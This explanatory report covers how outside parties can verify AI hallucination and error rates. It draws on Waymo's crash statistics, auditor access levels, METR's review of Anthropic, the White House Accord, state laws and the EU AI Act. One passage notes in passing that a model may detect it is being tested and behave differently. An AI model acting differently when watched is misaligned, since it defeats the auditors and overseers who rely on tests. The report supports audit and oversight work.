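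Waymo publishes the data behind these figures and identifies the federal report for each crash, so an outsider can repeat the calculation or change an assumption.

### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted crashes itself from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. That almost matches Waymo's figure, although the IIHS count covered an earlier period and only about 50 million driverless miles.

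IIHS also compared all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The overall figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what to expect in one city.

The researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates from the federal reports, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They then judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each remaining crash. They decided that 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, though someone else might have judged differently. Until a rule change in 2025, the rules required a report even when a car scraped its underside on a driveway. IIHS concluded that the reporting system is not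 good enough for continuous monitoring as driverless fleets grow.

The larger gap is that companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Waymo's competitor Zoox, but that could mean a safe fleet that drove a lot or a dangerous one that drove very little.

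Readers also have to trust Waymo's own mileage figure, though an error there is unlikely to change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its injury crash rate would still be about 80% below the human rate. The advantage would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

Analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The 82% figure therefore doesn't apply to a country road in snow. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. The 82% figure also pools all its driverless miles to date, across many versions of the software, so it could hide a recent change for better or worse.

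The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That is the right group for estimating the effect of replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars, but a sober, alert driver is presumably safer than average. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

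### What a checkable field error rate requires

Mandatory reports work fairly well for injury crashes because a crash leaves evidence, and the other people involved can complain. A hallucination may leave no evidence if the reader believes it. If a law made developers report known hallucinations, the count would include only those that somebody noticed, and a product whose users never checked its answers would look the safest. Someone independent of the vendor needs to draw a random sample of AI-written text and compare it with a record of the truth, such as a recording of the consultation. They also need to publish their instructions, because the instructions changed the count so much in Fox and colleagues' test.

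A vendor has to disclose how many notes or answers its product wrote, as Waymo discloses how many miles its cars drove. Without that total, ten reported errors would be as hard to interpret as Zoox's ten crashes.

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and in 20% of physicians' own notes for the same consultations. The AI notes were about one and a half times as likely to contain a hallucination, which is more useful to know than the alarming 31% alone. Whoever checks the AI has to apply the same standard to people doing the same work, ideally without knowing which notes are which.

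A hospital could do this for common errors without a very large study. If it compared 400 AI-drafted notes with 400 written by physicians and found those same rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 5 to 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to show which kind of note has more hallucinations.

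## Outside auditors and what the new rules let them check

A hospital that records consultations can check AI-drafted notes itself. For most published error rates, though, only the developer has the evidence. In a third-party audit, an outside body gets access to that evidence and checks the developer's claim. In 2026 several AI companies gave outside evaluators much deeper access than before, mainly to assess the risk of catastrophes. Evaluators could check hallucination rates in much the same way, but hardly any of the new rules would require a developer to allow it.

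### What each level of access can verify

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access by how much an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter prompts and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and white-box access gives the auditor full access to the system. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and released the system.

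Outside-the-box access is usually more useful than white-box access for checking an error rate, because the developer's test records can show how many of the model's answers were false, while nobody can read that from its internal parameters. The table breaks access down by what an auditor of an error rate would need.

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can verify | What remains uncertain |
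|---|---|---|
| The public product | How often it errs on the auditor's own questions | The developer's figure, if its questions or settings are private |
| The developer's questions and the exact model version, prompts, tools and settings | Whether a repeat of the test gives a similar rate | Whether the developer's grader was right |
| The original outputs, grading instructions and verdicts | The count, and how often the grader missed errors or raised false alarms | Whether the developer ran other tests |
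| Logs of ordinary use | The field error rate, if the auditor draws the sample | Errors that only outside records would reveal, such as a patient's allergy |
| Unpublished results and internal reports | Whether the developer published its most favourable result | Tests that nobody recorded |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because it lets auditors try situations that have not yet come up in use. Such access was enough for the Stanford researchers to disprove the claim of hallucination-free legal research. Black-box results can still differ from how the system behaves in practice, although the paper argues that they are certain to match. A model may detect that it is being tested, and a company can give testers a different version from the one it releases, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

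Selective reporting is the hardest problem for an auditor, because a list of the developer's tests helps only if it is complete. An auditor could check the list against the company's computing records, since every test uses processor time.

### METR's review of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest recent review of an AI company's internal figures. In it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much faster Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models. METR did not count false statements or audit any hallucination rate, but its review shows what outsiders can learn from a company's private records and how little of that they may be able to publish.

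Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and put in the hours of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented and saying it had also seen forecasts for a future model.

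METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the table's terms, METR had the unpublished results but could not repeat the tests behind them, so it might not have noticed if Anthropic had scored an unreleased model wrongly.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*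 that including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opened with the "twice as quickly" figure, so readers who stopped there would have missed how wide the range was.

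A good auditor also judges whether evidence deserves any weight, which checking the developer's arithmetic can't show. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

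### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

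METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

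Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and its staff thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers couldn't tell from the wording how close the estimate was to 2. A vendor could do the same with a hallucination rate. Suppose it finds errors in 97 of 10,000 outputs and advertises a rate "below 1%". The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the true rate could easily be above 1%. An auditor with the counts could immediately tell this result from one with five errors in 10,000, but someone who sees only the advertisement couldn't.

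### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR stated that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also listed what it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the list included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

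Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can check that the published benchmark scores fit a range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't check why METR chose a value near the middle. The public also lacked the evidence after the Texas agreement with Pieces Technologies, whereas METR at least described what was missing.

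Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report. That study examined a different risk, and its findings may have depended less on commercial secrets.

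Anthropic also controlled part of the review's scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nothing suggests Anthropic was avoiding a bad result. Still, an auditor of hallucination rates would be in a weak position if the developer could cancel a recount of errors partway through.

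### How far the same effort would go on hallucinations

Much of METR's uncertainty came from its subject, because there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI risk is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A hallucination rate can be such a claim if the developer defines an error and states the total used to calculate the rate. Auditors could therefore check one with more confidence than METR had in its estimate.

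METR's team worked for the equivalent of about 1,100 hours. At five minutes per output, specialists could check about 13,000 outputs in that time. If they found no errors, the rule of three would support an error rate below roughly 1 in 4,400. A sample of that size is more than enough to test a typical claim of 1%, but far too small to test the 1 in 100,000 that Pieces advertised.

Auditors could save time by starting from the developer's own grading. Suppose the developer's grader has flagged 100 of 10,000 outputs as errors. The auditors read all 100 and a random 3,000 of the rest, which takes about 260 hours. If they confirm every flag and find no missed errors, the grader has probably missed no more than about 10, which would put the error rate at no more than about 1.1%. If they read only 300 of the rest and found no missed errors, the grader could still have missed about 100, and the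 error rate could be as high as 2%.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

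The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Companies face no penalty for missing these dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

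The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company can meet it before any audit begins. The announced terms concern model safety and do not mention hallucination rates. A company could still ask its auditor to check one, but auditors currently seem to have other priorities. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. An assessment of deception might turn up invented facts but would not produce a hallucination rate for ordinary questions.

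Some companies had already started naming outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would serve as evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and said this met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible but thinks the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

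### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot inventing a court case falls far below that threshold. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban does not cover a false hallucination rate.

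New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require anyone to verify an error rate.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Since the law otherwise resembles the other two, the audits will probably focus on whether developers follow their safety frameworks. In that case, an auditor would need to check a hallucination rate only if the framework relied on one.

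These laws also apply only to the largest developers. They would not cover Pieces or most vendors that build medical or legal products on other companies' models, because those vendors are too small or don't train such models themselves. Auditing the company that made the underlying model will do little to help buyers of those products, because the vendor's own prompts, search tools and documents can greatly change the error rate.

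### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating published error rates. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy for their purpose, and providers must declare that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article covers only high-risk systems, which include tools that help judges research the law but not similar tools used by law firms.

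An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

Article 15 does not mention hallucinations or prescribe a way of counting errors. It directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, a provider can largely choose its own measure. It could report the share of summaries that agree with the patient's record or the share of sentences that do, and the second figure would usually be much higher.

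Whether an outsider checks the declared accuracy depends on the system. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own compliance. For a medical device that needs outside approval, an independent body reviews the AI requirements as part of that process. The provider must keep signed and dated test reports, which regulators can ask to see. A body with those reports could recount the errors if the file included the outputs, but Article 15 does not require the file to include them.

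| Rule | Key date | Outside check | Must the outsider check an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Yes, voluntarily | Not in the announced terms |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Yes | Probably not |
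| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | For some products | Declared accuracy is part of the review, with no set method |

Even the EU's duty will depend on regulators using their powers, as the many missing drug-trial results show.

### The frontier-auditing proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It covers hallucinations more clearly than the American rules do. One of its four risk categories is unintended behaviour, which includes harm from unreliable performance, and it gives false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent.

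The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They recommend that the leading companies reach the second level soon, and say the upper two are not yet feasible.

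A label saying what the auditor did would help readers of a hallucination rate. "Independently audited" could mean that the auditor recalculated a percentage from the developer's spreadsheet, or that the auditor drew a fresh sample and graded it.

Two of the proposals would matter a lot for error rates. Auditors could define their own measures instead of just validating the company's, so a developer could not get approval for a test made of easy questions. An audit's conclusions would also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, which makes annual audits too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and had published system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, so a hallucination rate audited in March would by then have described a model three generations old.

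Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive fields such as health. This may be the quickest way to get audited hallucination rates, since a public hospital could write the requirement into its next contract without waiting for a new law. The hospital could base its list of what to ask for on the disclosure standards that government bodies have already drafted.

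Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they would gain from more demand for audits. This doesn't justify dismissing the proposals, but it strengthens the case for the independent studies of audit quality that the paper itself recommends.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The result can be misleading even if every auditor is honest, because the count depends heavily on the grading standard, as it did in Fox and colleagues' review of medical notes. Suppose three audit firms use different standards, which would give the same product hallucination rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. The developer can get the lowest rate by hiring the first firm, without that firm misreporting anything.

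Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. Such a body could prevent lenient in-house rules by setting one definition of an error for each kind of product. It would not remove the auditors' conflict of interest, because even under the Board's oversight, listed companies pay their own auditors. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

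METR avoids part of the financial conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator can depend on a company for access as well as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. During the assessment, one member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a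 colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

The November reports answer some of this criticism. METR said publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold, and told readers how much the company had redacted, although it acknowledged that criticising redactions could lose it access in future. This is good evidence that its staff were willing to say unwelcome things. The point about authority still stands, because METR could not stop Anthropic from dropping the check on computing power, whereas a bank can't end an inspection by its regulator in that way.

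### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors publish. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents outside evaluators as the solution because they can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also think public disclosure alone can't work. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

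The trade-secret argument is much weaker for hallucination rates. Anthropic said it was concerned that METR's evidence could speed up its competitors. Knowing that a model gave 412 wrong answers and abstained 900 times on a 10,000-question test would not help a competitor build a better one. Neither would knowing the definition of an error or the grader's false-alarm rate. Publishing these numbers might embarrass the developer, but it would not reveal a trade secret. A developer might reasonably want to protect the hidden prompts that guide its product, but an auditor can check those without publishing them.

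Privacy is a stronger objection, because auditing a field error rate means reading other people's conversations or medical notes. The auditor can work on the developer's computers, use only conversations whose users have agreed to it, and take away only the counts. Removing names and other details first would protect users further, but it can mislead a grader, so the auditor would need to compare a small sample before and after removal. For medical notes, the hospital could appoint the auditor and keep the records on its own systems.

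Access also does little good if nobody can repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An auditor who publishes the grading instructions and sampling method lets a second auditor draw a new sample and check whether the rate holds, even if the conversations stay private.
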